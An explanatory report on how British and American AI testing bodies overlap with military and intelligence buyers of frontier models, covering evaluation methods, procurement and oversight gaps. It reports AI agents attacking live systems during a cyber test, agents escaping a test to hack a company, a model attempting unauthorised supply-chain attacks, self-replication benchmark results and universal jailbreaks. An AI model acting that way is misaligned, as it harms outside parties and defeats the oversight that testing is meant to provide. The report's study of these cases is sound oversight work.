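# Government AI testing bodies that are also military customers of the models they test

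## Who tests AI models for governments and who buys them

Governments test advanced AI models to learn whether the models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer network. They concentrate on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, such as recent versions of ChatGPT and Claude. The British and American governments also want frontier models for their armed forces and intelligence services. Usually one office tests the models and another buys them, but the offices can share laboratories, secrets, staff or a minister. One American agency, the National Security Agency (NSA), both evaluates models and uses them. A government that wants a model might test it less honestly, and outsiders have trouble checking because much of the testing is secret.

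### What the tests measure

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including harmful things it could help a person do. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's testing body, had several models attempt a 32-step attack on a corporate network. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the attack would usually take a skilled human hacker 20 hours and that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster. The significance of such a result depends on the network under attack. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, can exploit systems with weak security. It left the harder case of networks with active monitoring and defenders who respond in real time for later work.

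Uplift is how much better a person or group performs a harmful task with the model than without it. Suppose 30 of 100 novices complete a laboratory procedure with a model's help, and 20 of 100 complete it with only a search engine. The uplift is ten percentage points. A model can score very well on a virology exam and still give little uplift if the novices could have found the same material elsewhere or if they struggle mainly with handling the equipment.

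In red-teaming, testers try to make a model fail or produce harmful output. They often target its safeguards, the training and filters that lead it to refuse dangerous requests. Testers who want to measure the model's underlying ability may prefer a copy with reduced safeguards or none, and developers frequently supply one.

Buyers also run tests, called test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). They use them mostly to check whether the system works as required for their own staff, whereas a capability evaluation measures what the system could do for any user. A model can pass one kind of test and fail the other.

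### Tester, customer and regulator

A government can test an AI model to find out what the model can do, pay for it or use it as a customer, and regulate it by banning it or setting conditions on its release.

UK AISI tests AI models but has no regulatory power, according to The Star. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of NIST, the standards institute in the Commerce Department. Voluntary agreements with developers let CAISI examine models before release. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's announcement *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

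The regulator's role is harder to identify in the United States. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on AI and cybersecurity, on 2 June 2026. Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the order invites companies to give the government 30 days to test a new model before other trusted partners receive it, but does not create a licensing system. According to the same report, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, so officials have acted as regulators at least once without such a system. Three days after signing the order, Trump signed a memorandum to widen military and intelligence use of AI, directing the national security agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their own professionals.

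The American purchases are the easiest to follow. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each award had a ceiling of $200 million, which the department did not promise to spend in full (CDAO, 2025). The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which is based on a freedom-of-information lawsuit, quotes the contracts as calling for prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". In May 2026 eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and xAI's parent SpaceX, agreed to put their technology on classified networks "for lawful operational use", according to DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies excluding Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic, which had fallen out with the department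 over limits on military use, was not among them. For unclassified work the Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, which started with Google's Gemini in December 2025 and added ChatGPT and Grok at the end of August 2026. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported 1.7 million users in a workforce of 3 million. By 10 September about 90% of the classified work had moved from Anthropic's models to those of other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), and the Pentagon's research chief, Emil Michael, expected the rest to follow within the month.

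Neither UK AISI nor CAISI made any of these purchases, and neither buys models for soldiers. CAISI's stated job is to be industry's main government contact for testing, joint research and good practice. Britain's military buyer is the Ministry of Defence, whose Defence AI Centre invited suppliers to an industry day in July 2026. The notice for the ministry's *Programme Frontier* describes a multi-year effort to use frontier AI for "enduring warfighter advantage", starting with tools that reduce the ministry's own cyber risk.

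### Four degrees of closeness

In the British and American arrangements, the tester and the customer are, from closest to most distant, the same agency, parts of the same department, members of a joint taskforce, or only parts of the same government.

The NSA, America's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, belongs in the same-agency class. Executive Order 14409 gives it a leading part in classified benchmarking, which determines which models have dangerous cyber abilities. The NSA was also using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026, according to two people cited in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the Financial Times later reported that it used the model in offensive cyber operations. About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were at the agency to adapt the model, according to The Decoder's summary of that report, *Anthropic's Mythos model is reportedly powering NSA offensive cyber ops*.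 The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, has tested Claude for dangerous nuclear knowledge. It belongs in the same class to the extent that its weapons laboratories use the model they test.

The tie is less direct when the customer is another part of the tester's department. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so it also has this tie to CDAO and the armed services, which buy models for other purposes. In the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, for example, the department's leaders were trying to remove Anthropic from their systems while the NSA, which is under their authority, was using Anthropic's newest model and was about to start benchmarking models like it.

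CAISI is connected to military customers through a taskforce it chairs, Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). The founding members included CDAO, the NSA, and the Energy Department with ten of its laboratories. Members develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (November 2024), which was published before CAISI took its present form. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part. A CAISI evaluation can therefore include evaluators from agencies that are military customers, although CAISI itself buys nothing for the military.

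UK AISI and the Ministry of Defence are separate parts of the UK government, but in practice they are somewhat closer than an organisation chart suggests. When ministers gave the institute its present name in February 2025, they also announced that it would assess risks with the ministry's science laboratory, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Its interim director in 2026, Adam Beaumont, had been a senior AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Axios reported that the NSA's British counterparts have said they get access to Mythos through UK AISI. If so, the institute gives an intelligence user access to the model as well as testing it. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a civilian overlap too, in trials of frontier models for defending public-sector networks. The trials are led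 by a centre that the institute's parent department runs jointly with GCHQ's cyber security arm. These links do not make UK AISI a military buyer.

### Independence and publicity

Closeness matters mainly because it affects a testing body's independence, meaning its freedom to choose, run, judge and report a test without direction from those who gain or lose by the result. Those parties include the developer. A testing body that depends on the developer to grant access voluntarily has a reason to stay on good terms with it, whatever the body's relations with the army.

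Publicity is how much people outside government and the developer can learn about a test's existence, method and result. It is separate from independence. A weapons laboratory could run an independent test in secret, doing it exactly as its scientists thought right and reporting the result only to cleared officials. A procurement office could publish every question and score from a test that wasn't independent because the office had designed it to suit its favourite supplier. Outsiders usually rely on publicity to check independence, so when a test is secret they have to take the tester's freedom on trust.

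CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called for "independent, rigorous measurement science" in the May 2026 announcement, which also provides for evaluators from other agencies and testing in classified environments. CAISI's testing may meet that standard, but readers cannot verify this from the announcement. The Congressional Research Service notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about testing.

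Buyers also disclose little. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in July 2026 that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information about contractual guardrails" for its AI tools (Warren (2026), in *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*). Jack Shanahan, who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, told DefenseScoop that officials should explain to the public how they test suppliers' models and can do so without discussing anything sensitive.

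### How a buyer's interest could reach a test

A customer could influence a test by choosing its domain. Executive Order 14409 selects models by their cyber abilities, which an agency like the NSA also wants to use. Such a procedure misses models that are dangerous in other ways. The 2025 contracts created another route for influence by allowing the companies to receive the Pentagon's benchmark datasets for its own use cases. Developers tend to improve the abilities that tests measure, and a developer that has the test questions can also train towards them.

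The danger threshold, the level of ability or risk at which a model counts as too dangerous, is vulnerable to pressure because it depends on judgement. A secret threshold is even more vulnerable because outsiders can't tell when it changes.

The interests of safety testers and military users diverge most concretely in how they grade refusals. When a model refuses a dangerous request, a safety tester records a success, but a military user may record a fault. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the Pentagon had released a contract document in which it asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI replied that this was a draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the signed contract omits it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation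 within hours. Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon proposed the clause, so it is fairly clear that the Pentagon wanted fewer refusals, even if OpenAI never agreed. The clause concerns the model and not its evaluation, but it would become a testing problem if the people who wanted fewer refusals also graded them.

An intelligence agency that uses a model to attack foreign networks has a reason to withhold detailed test results on what the model can do, because they would help its targets prepare. But the public and the owners of vulnerable systems may need those same results.

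When a supplier is in dispute with its customer, officials who have called the company a security risk would find a bad test result useful, while colleagues who depend on its model would prefer a good one. If Axios' sources were right, the Defense Department had both groups in April 2026. All of these are possible ways to influence a test, and they are weaker evidence of influence than a test result that someone changed would be.

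There is still a serious case for involving customers in testing, because they often know the most. TRAINS exists so that each agency can lend specialists and technical infrastructure, and a civilian office has few other places to find people who understand nuclear weapon design or a secure room in which to discuss it. Customers also have a reason to test well, since an army that puts an unreliable model into its planning systems will suffer the consequences. The June 2026 memorandum requires that models for national security use be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". If customers don't do the testing, it may fall to others with a stake in the results. Under the 2025 contracts, the developers themselves were to supply the Pentagon with forecasts of risks from their products. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that this was a conflict of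 interest and called for independent assessment.

Self-interest gives a customer reason to test carefully only for harms it would suffer itself. An agency will want to know whether a model gives its analysts wrong answers. It has much less at stake if the same model, once released to the public, helps a criminal break into a hospital. So a customer's TEVV may be excellent, but its judgement of the danger to everyone else could still be biased.

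### An illustration of how a threshold moves

The direction of that bias is not obvious. In an example with invented numbers, a tester believes that a model will cause serious harm with probability *p*. The harm to society would be *H* = 100, and restricting the model would mean losing benefits worth *C* = 10. A neutral tester restricts the model when the expected harm exceeds the lost benefits (*pH* > *C*), so its threshold is 10/100, or 10%. A tester that is also a customer adjusts *C* for its own gain or loss from the restriction.

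| Position of the tester | Restricts when | Threshold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No stake in the model | 100*p* > 10 | 10% |
| Restriction takes away a use worth 15 to the tester | 100*p* > 10 + 15 | 25% |
| Restriction leaves the tester with exclusive use, worth 5 | 100*p* > 10 − 5 | 5% |

If a model has a 15% chance of causing the harm, the neutral tester restricts it, but the tester that would lose its own access releases it. At 7%, the neutral tester releases the model, but the tester that would gain exclusive use restricts it. Being a military customer can therefore make a tester too lax if the restriction would also apply to it, or too strict if it would be exempt.

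UK AISI and CAISI cannot restrict anything themselves, so for them "restrict" means "advise restriction". The calculations also assume that the tester estimates *p* honestly. A tester bound to a fixed 10% threshold could get the same result by reporting 9% when the evidence pointed to 15%, and an outsider without the test data could not tell.

Mythos Preview partly resembles the bottom row of the table. Anthropic, not a government, limited the model to about 40 organisations because of its offensive cyber abilities, and the NSA was reportedly one of them. An agency in that position has access that the general public lacks, and it would lose part of that advantage if it found the model safe enough for everyone to use.

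## The UK AI Security Institute and its defence partners

In Britain, the body that tests AI models is separate from the military that buys them, and the clearest tie between the two is a defence laboratory. That tie exists partly because of what the tests cover. When the UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, it argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can evaluate models for national-security risks, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. Defence scientists and intelligence officers hold much of that knowledge.

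### The new name

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Munich Security Conference that the body would become the AI Security Institute. It would focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, according to the government's press release. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Ten days later Kyle (2025) wrote to the Commons science committee that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes.

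Kyle named several partners, including the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, would contribute expertise, and the Home Office would work with a new team on criminal misuse. He also listed the Laboratory for AI Security Research, a partnership of government, universities and industry that began in late 2024 and whose members include GCHQ and Dstl.

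In the press release Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Kyle (2025) added in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". Heidy Khlaaf (2025) of the AI Now Institute saw a larger shift, and took the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning to frontier AI for defence. She warned that superficial tests could clear models for that use before they were ready, and she wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry. The press release gives some support to her last point, because it also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore how AI could improve public services. The government was therefore dealing with a company as a potential supplier on the same day that it promised to test such companies' models more closely for security risks.

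The institute's publication record supports Kyle's claim fairly well. In May 2024, nine months before its name changed, the institute had already reported tests of cyber, chemical and biological abilities, according to the publication list in its *Updates on AISI's work*. After the change it continued to study subjects that have little to do with weapons, such as whether chatbots misinform voters or flatter their users. But its work on crime did grow, with new publications on fraud and on AI-generated images of child abuse.

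Khlaaf was right about the direction of defence policy, since the Ministry of Defence opened Programme Frontier to suppliers in 2026. There is less evidence so far for her fear of lenient testing. The institute does not certify models for military use. By December 2025 it had found universal jailbreaks in every system whose safeguards it had tested. These attacks get a model to answer many kinds of forbidden request. A tester that wanted to please buyers or developers would have little reason to publish that result. But the institute's publication list includes no safety evaluation of a model for military use, which is the setting that worried Khlaaf.

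### A testing body that ministers can move

The institute began as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no statute of its own, so ministers can change its name or priorities by announcement. Kyle told the science committee that he had "instructed" it to take a leading role in testing models from every country, open or closed. The instruction was sensible, but it shows that the institute can choose its own tests only if ministers don't intervene.

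In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished the science department. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) put the institute in the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and responsibility for AI adoption in the civil service. The institute now shares a department with civilian officials who want to use the models. Jade Leung, the institute's vice-chair, also advises the Prime Minister's AI Taskforce on security, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The taskforce's job includes using AI for growth and public-sector reform. These civilian links are at least as likely as the link with the Ministry of Defence to let a customer's interests influence a British test. Giving testing bodies a basis in statute, as has been proposed, would make this sort of reorganisation harder.

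The institute has no power to obtain a model or block its release. In an October 2025 answer to a parliamentary question, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan described testing before and after release as a voluntary collaboration with developers (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In a June 2026 exchange in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a minister attributed the institute's early access to developers' respect for it.

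Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September 2026. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both companies to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews, according to a Politico report summarised by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI*. A senior American official defended the request on the ground that the companies were American. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) report in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that access resumed after 17 days, and conclude that the institute can no longer take its privileged access for granted.

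This is the clearest reported case of an outside party interfering with the institute's tests, and that party was a foreign government. The same government buys models from some of the same companies for its armed forces, but no public evidence connects the request with those purchases. Britain's Ministry of Defence had no reported role in it.

The dependence on goodwill matters for British intelligence too. If Axios was right that the NSA's British counterparts get Mythos through the institute, they have a stake in its good relations with developers and might prefer it not to offend one. There is no sign that such a preference has softened its reports. Four days after Politico's story, the institute reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, had attempted unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. These attacks compromise software that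 other people rely on.

### What Dstl contributes

Kyle's letter to the science committee contains the fullest official description of Dstl's role. He wrote that the institute's scientists "collaborate closely" with Dstl to assess the dual-use scientific capabilities of advanced AI, meaning those with both peaceful and military uses. Kyle used the present tense and said that the institute would continue to work with its partners, so the collaboration probably began before the announcement.

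Dstl most likely supplies expert judgement. Its scientists at Porton Down, in Wiltshire, work on defence against chemical and biological weapons. Unlike most civilian scientists, they can help choose questions that measure a real obstacle for an attacker, and can tell whether a model's instructions for making a toxin would work or would fail at a step that a general chemist might miss.

The press release, the letter and the written statement do not give the terms of the partnership. Kyle did not disclose who pays for Dstl's time, whether its staff join the institute on loan, or whether the ministry receives results. The Star reported that the institute's roughly 100 employees came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, but this does not establish that any came from Dstl.

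Some results must still reach the ministry, because Dstl is part of it and Dstl's scientists cannot assess a model without seeing its output. Kyle also promised to share the institute's research with Britain's allies, and it would be odd to withhold those findings from the ministry's own experts. It is unknown whether Dstl passes the findings to the people who buy AI for the armed forces. Those buyers would have little use for a test of whether a model helps novices grow a virus. They would learn more from a detailed cyber result, but Kyle named the NCSC as the partner for cyber.

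### What the ministry buys

The Ministry of Defence's purchases are harder to trace than the Pentagon's. In January 2025 the defence minister Maria Eagle told an MP that the ministry had to draw on outside expertise because so much AI has both civilian and military uses, according to the UK Defence Journal's *Balancing public and private sector roles in defence AI* (2025). Programme Frontier shows that the ministry wants the kind of model the institute tests.

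The clearest overlap between testing and defence buying is with Google. In September 2025 the ministry announced a contract with Google Cloud, worth about £400 million, for secure cloud computing to hold defence data. The institute has tested Google's Gemini and found gaps in its safeguards, and in December 2025 it expanded its research partnership with Google DeepMind, which develops Gemini. The ministry's announcement did not include a purchase of Gemini, and nothing suggests that the contract affected the institute's tests.

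The British case lacks the strongest form of conflict of interest, because the institute does not buy models for the ministry or answer to the defence secretary. The ministry could influence a result only through Dstl's scientists or through ministers, and no one has published evidence that it has done so.

### What the institute publishes

The institute publishes a lot for a body that works with intelligence agencies, but it discloses more in some domains than in others. It states on its website that it cannot publish all its methods and research aims because its work is sensitive, and it keeps the details of high-risk tasks secret to prevent misuse. The table covers its own publications in 2025 and 2026.

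| Domain | Results for named models | Results in aggregate or without model names |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber | Yes, including Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 | Success rates by difficulty and length of task |
| Chemical and biological | None listed for a frontier model | Scores against PhD-level experts; help given to novices |
| Autonomy and loss of control | Yes, including several Claude models and GPT-6 Astra | Success on long software tasks and on steps towards self-replication |
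| Conventional military | None | None |

The aggregate figures come mainly from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), which draws on two years of work with more than 30 models. It plots the best performance so far at each date and leaves out most of the models' names, so it shows how fast the field is moving but not which company's model is more dangerous. One comparison of safeguards would be useful to a buyer, but it identifies the models only as "Model A" and "Model B". An expert needed 10 minutes to break Model A's safeguards with a publicly known attack, while breaking those of Model B, released six months later, took more than seven hours and a new attack.

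For chemistry and biology, the institute wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. People with PhDs scored 48% on the chemistry set and 38% on the biology set, and the best models exceeded the human score by up to 60%. The institute also measured uplift directly and found that non-experts who used frontier models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet. This is a ratio of odds, not probabilities, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 54% of the model group would have.

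Writing a workable protocol is easier than carrying it out. The AI Security Institute reported that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures but said it hoped to release more later. Outsiders trying to judge the danger need those figures more than the question-and-answer scores.

The institute published RepliBench, an autonomy benchmark that tests whether a model could copy itself to other computers without help. Average success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, although the tasks are simplified and no model had tried to replicate itself unprompted. By mid-2025 models could complete more than 40% of software tasks that take a person over an hour, up from under 5% in late 2023.

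The institute's publication list has nothing on how well models perform conventional military tasks, such as choosing targets or planning an operation. The institute may not test for this, since its remit concerns harm from misuse and loss of control. Dstl or the Defence AI Centre may do so in secret as part of the ministry's own checks on what it buys (TEVV). Either way, the public has no British test results for the uses a military customer cares about most.

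Fear of misuse explains the institute's pattern of secrecy better than a customer's interest does. An intelligence agency that wanted to attack foreign networks would have reason to keep cyber results secret, yet the institute publishes more about named models' cyber abilities than about their abilities in any other area, including a joint assessment with CAISI of the Chinese model Kimi K3. It discloses least about chemistry and biology, where a detailed task description could help someone build a weapon. This is only indirect evidence, because the agencies could still be holding back results on well-defended networks.

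In August 2026 the institute also disclosed a failure of its own, in which AI agents acted against real people and organisations during a cyber test. It had given the agents internet access to imitate the tools of a real attacker, and in a few runs they used it on live systems. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, added real-time monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, and resumed most of its work around the start of October with the NCSC's support. The disclosure is some evidence that the institute does not hide embarrassing results, though the evidence is weaker if it expected the victims to go public.

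### How one cyber evaluation works

The institute sorted the cyber tests in the Trends Report into four levels of difficulty, based on the skill and experience a person would need. The easiest tasks suit a technical person with no security training, and the next level suits an apprentice with less than a year's experience. Above these are practitioner tasks and then expert tasks, which typically require more than ten years' experience. The tests check whether models can find and exploit flaws in code, develop malicious software and get round cryptographic checks. The institute usually ran each task ten times for each model and recorded the average success rate.

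In late 2023, models completed apprentice-level tasks less than 9% of the time. By the third quarter of 2025, the best models averaged 50%. A model first completed an expert-level task earlier that year.

The institute also estimated the length of task, in human working time, that a model had a 50% chance of completing. That length rose from under 10 minutes in early 2023 to more than an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Narayan (2026) told the Commons in September 2026, in *Artificial intelligence update*, that newer tests showed a doubling time of five months since late 2024, and that the latest models were well ahead of even that trend. At the five-month rate, task length grows about 5.3-fold in a year, compared with about 2.8-fold at the eight-month rate.

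Separate tasks do not show whether a model can carry out a whole attack, so the institute also built cyber ranges, networks of computers that imitate a target. In one range, a model has to find nine "flags", short pieces of text that mark its progress. The Trends Report covers the first three. Models were getting better at finding the first flag, which a technical non-expert could reach, but seldom found the next two, which need an apprentice's skill. Models soon went further, and in spring 2026 GPT-5.5 became the second to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations from beginning to end.

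A model's test results depend partly on its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and instructions. The quality of a tester's scaffold therefore bears on whether outsiders can trust that tester. The institute's staff spent two weeks improving the scaffold for one leading model, then ran the new version 15 times and the old one 10 times, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small units of text that a model processes) per run. The new scaffold raised the success rate by 9.8 percentage points and reached 25% success with about 13% of the tokens the old one needed.

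A tester could therefore make a model look almost ten points weaker by putting less work into the test, without falsifying anything. A government that wanted a model to stay below a danger threshold could do this. Readers can allow for it in the institute's cyber results because the institute published the comparison. If the test were secret, they would have to trust that the staff had tried hard enough.

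### Who in Parliament can ask questions

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee was the natural body to oversee the institute because it covered the institute's parent department. The committee questioned the technology secretary on 8 July 2026, two weeks before the government announced where the department's functions would go. In a letter of 4 September, published as *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), its chair, Chi Onwurah, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient after OpenAI agents had escaped a test and hacked another company. Research Agenda's *Science committee to go back to its old remit* (2026) reported that the committee's official remit, by then about to change, would shrink to the Government Office for Science, which does not include the institute.

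The most persistent questions have since come from the business committee, whose remit is the business department, not the Cabinet Office. In a letter of 7 September to the institute's new director, Henry de Zoete, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. De Zoete was listed as a witness for a public hearing on 13 October, along with the Cabinet Office's most senior official. *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), published on 18 November, lists gaps in Britain's protections, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models and the question of a power to stop dangerous development.

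Other committees could pursue the defence side. The Defence Committee can question the ministry about Dstl. In an earlier House of Commons session with James Cartlidge, then a defence minister, the chair named Dstl among the many bodies that deal with defence AI. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, which has members from both Houses, could ask how the institute fits into wider security policy. None of these committees has a right to see classified test results, though ministers can choose to show them secret papers in private.

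Parliament created the Intelligence and Security Committee to examine secret work. Its nine members, from the Commons and the Lords, can obtain classified information from MI5, MI6 and GCHQ under the Justice and Security Act 2013, although a minister can veto disclosure and the prime minister can have sensitive passages removed from its reports. Outside those three agencies, the committee can examine only the activities listed in a memorandum of understanding with the prime minister. The original memorandum dates from 2013, ten years before the institute existed. Unless the institute has since been added, the committee has no clear right to examine it, and the institute's move to the Cabinet Office does not change that. The committee could approach the subject indirectly by asking GCHQ about the NCSC's work with the institute or about access to Mythos. Dstl would be harder to examine because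 it is not an intelligence agency.

Members of Parliament can therefore question the institute in public, but they have no right to see its secret information. The committee that is entitled to see such information may not be able to question the institute.

### Freedom of information

Anyone can ask the Cabinet Office or the Ministry of Defence for documents about the tests under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, but several exemptions could prevent their release. Section 24 allows a department to withhold information to safeguard national security, and section 26 applies where release would harm defence or the armed forces. Section 27 protects relations with other countries and could cover joint tests with the United States. Section 43 protects commercial interests. Under all four, officials have to weigh the public interest in disclosure against the reason for secrecy. Section 41 separately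 protects a developer's confidential information.

Section 23 sets a stricter rule for the intelligence agencies. It exempts any information that came from GCHQ or relates to it, and officials do not have to weigh the public interest. The NCSC is part of GCHQ, so the exemption covers most of what the institute does with it. Dstl is not on section 23's list, so a requester has a better legal chance of getting information about the institute's work with Dstl than about its work with the NCSC. It would be reasonable to start by requesting the funding and staffing terms of the Dstl agreement, because they would reveal much less about weapons than a test result would. If officials refused, the requester could appeal to the Information Commissioner and then to a tribunal.

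## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation under Commerce and the White House

Politicians can rearrange the American testing body as easily as the British one. It is an office within NIST, and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, has called for a law to make it permanent, according to the technology news site MeriTalk. Since 2025 the Trump administration has rewritten its mandate, renamed it twice, replaced its leaders and brought it closer to the White House. Military agencies have taken part in its work since before these changes, through the TRAINS taskforce. The public evidence that politicians direct the centre is now fairly strong, but there is much weaker evidence that a military customer has changed one of its tests. That evidence mostly shows that military customers have had opportunities to do so.

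### Two new names

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). Biden's executive order on AI also had developers submit their own safety test results to the government before releasing a model. Trump revoked that order on his first day back in office (Axios, *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026) but kept the institute.

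Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) on 3 June 2025. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He said CAISI would instead "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial systems secure.

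Lutnick kept most of the center's testing work. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and look for dangerous abilities in cyber, biology and chemistry. He added that it would assess foreign models for backdoors and hidden influence, and track how far American AI was ahead of its rivals. CAISI would also represent the United States against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

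The new name omits the word "safety." Lutnick's predecessor, Gina Raimondo, had described the institute's work with other agencies as a matter of both public safety and national security, but Lutnick's list of duties mentions only national security. His examples of "demonstrable risks" also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, although he did not present the examples as a complete list.

CAISI's new duties create a conflict of interest unrelated to the armed forces, because it has to both promote American AI and judge it. It also has to compare American models with Chinese ones while helping the American side to win. CAISI found that the Chinese model DeepSeek was less accurate, less secure and less cost-efficient, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models*. The finding may well be right, but it would be more convincing if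 CAISI had no stake in the outcome. CIO Dive, a trade publication, reported that IT trade groups reacted favourably to the reform, and that one welcomed the continued emphasis on voluntary testing.

The second renaming matters less, because it followed an executive order that applied to the whole executive branch and so is no evidence of a change in how the centre tests. Trump signed the order, published as The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September 2026. It told the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy*. The next day NIST updated its main page on AI, now titled *Super intelligence*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The Pentagon also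 had to adopt the term, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate, as Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

### The TRAINS taskforce

The Commerce Department under Gina Raimondo set up TRAINS in November 2024, and CAISI later took over as chair. NIST did not list what each member contributes, so the table's middle column is inferred from what each agency normally does.

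| Founding member | Likely contribution | Military customer? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Commerce, through the institute that became CAISI | The chair, agreements with developers, methods of measurement | No |
| Defense: Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) | Knowledge of how armed forces would use a model | Yes, it buys models |
| Defense: NSA | Skill in attacking and defending networks | Yes, it reportedly uses Mythos Preview |
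| Energy, with ten national laboratories | Nuclear and radiological knowledge, secure buildings | Partly, since the department maintains US nuclear weapons |
| Homeland Security, including its cybersecurity agency | Knowledge of power grids and other critical infrastructure | No |
| National Institutes of Health | Biology and medicine | No |

CAISI, a civilian standards office, obtains the model from the developer, and specialists from other agencies that use the models help design the test and may help run it. An NSA specialist could therefore help write a cyber test for a model that NSA colleagues already use or want.

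CAISI has little choice but to rely on such people. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. Lutnick's statement also limited CAISI to leading unclassified evaluations, so it may have even less control over classified ones, for which it would most need other agencies' facilities and cleared experts.

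The taskforce's subjects include "conventional military capabilities", a field in which UK AISI has published nothing. A high score on a test of whether a model can plan an air strike could be evidence both of what an enemy might do with the model and that the Pentagon should buy it. NIST did not explain whether it meant such tests to assess threats or to inform purchases. Its public description of TRAINS also contains no procedure for settling disagreements between members, and no rule that keeps an agency from helping to test a model it hopes to buy.

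These are weaknesses in the design, but no one has published evidence that CDAO, the NSA or any other TRAINS member has used them to get a test dropped, a score changed or a conclusion softened.

In spring 2026 the White House considered giving the military a much larger role in AI testing. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity, discussed a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI for use by federal, state and local governments. Two people familiar with the matter told Axios that the plan was fairly far along, while a White House official dismissed talk of possible executive orders as speculation. The Pentagon, itself a customer of AI developers, would have tested models that a city government or welfare office wanted to use. A month later Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the NSA its leading role in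 classified cyber benchmarking.

The plan is the best evidence here that officials wanted a military customer to control the testing. But the people reportedly discussing it worked in the White House, and Axios did not report that the Pentagon had asked for that control.

### The agreements of 5 May 2026

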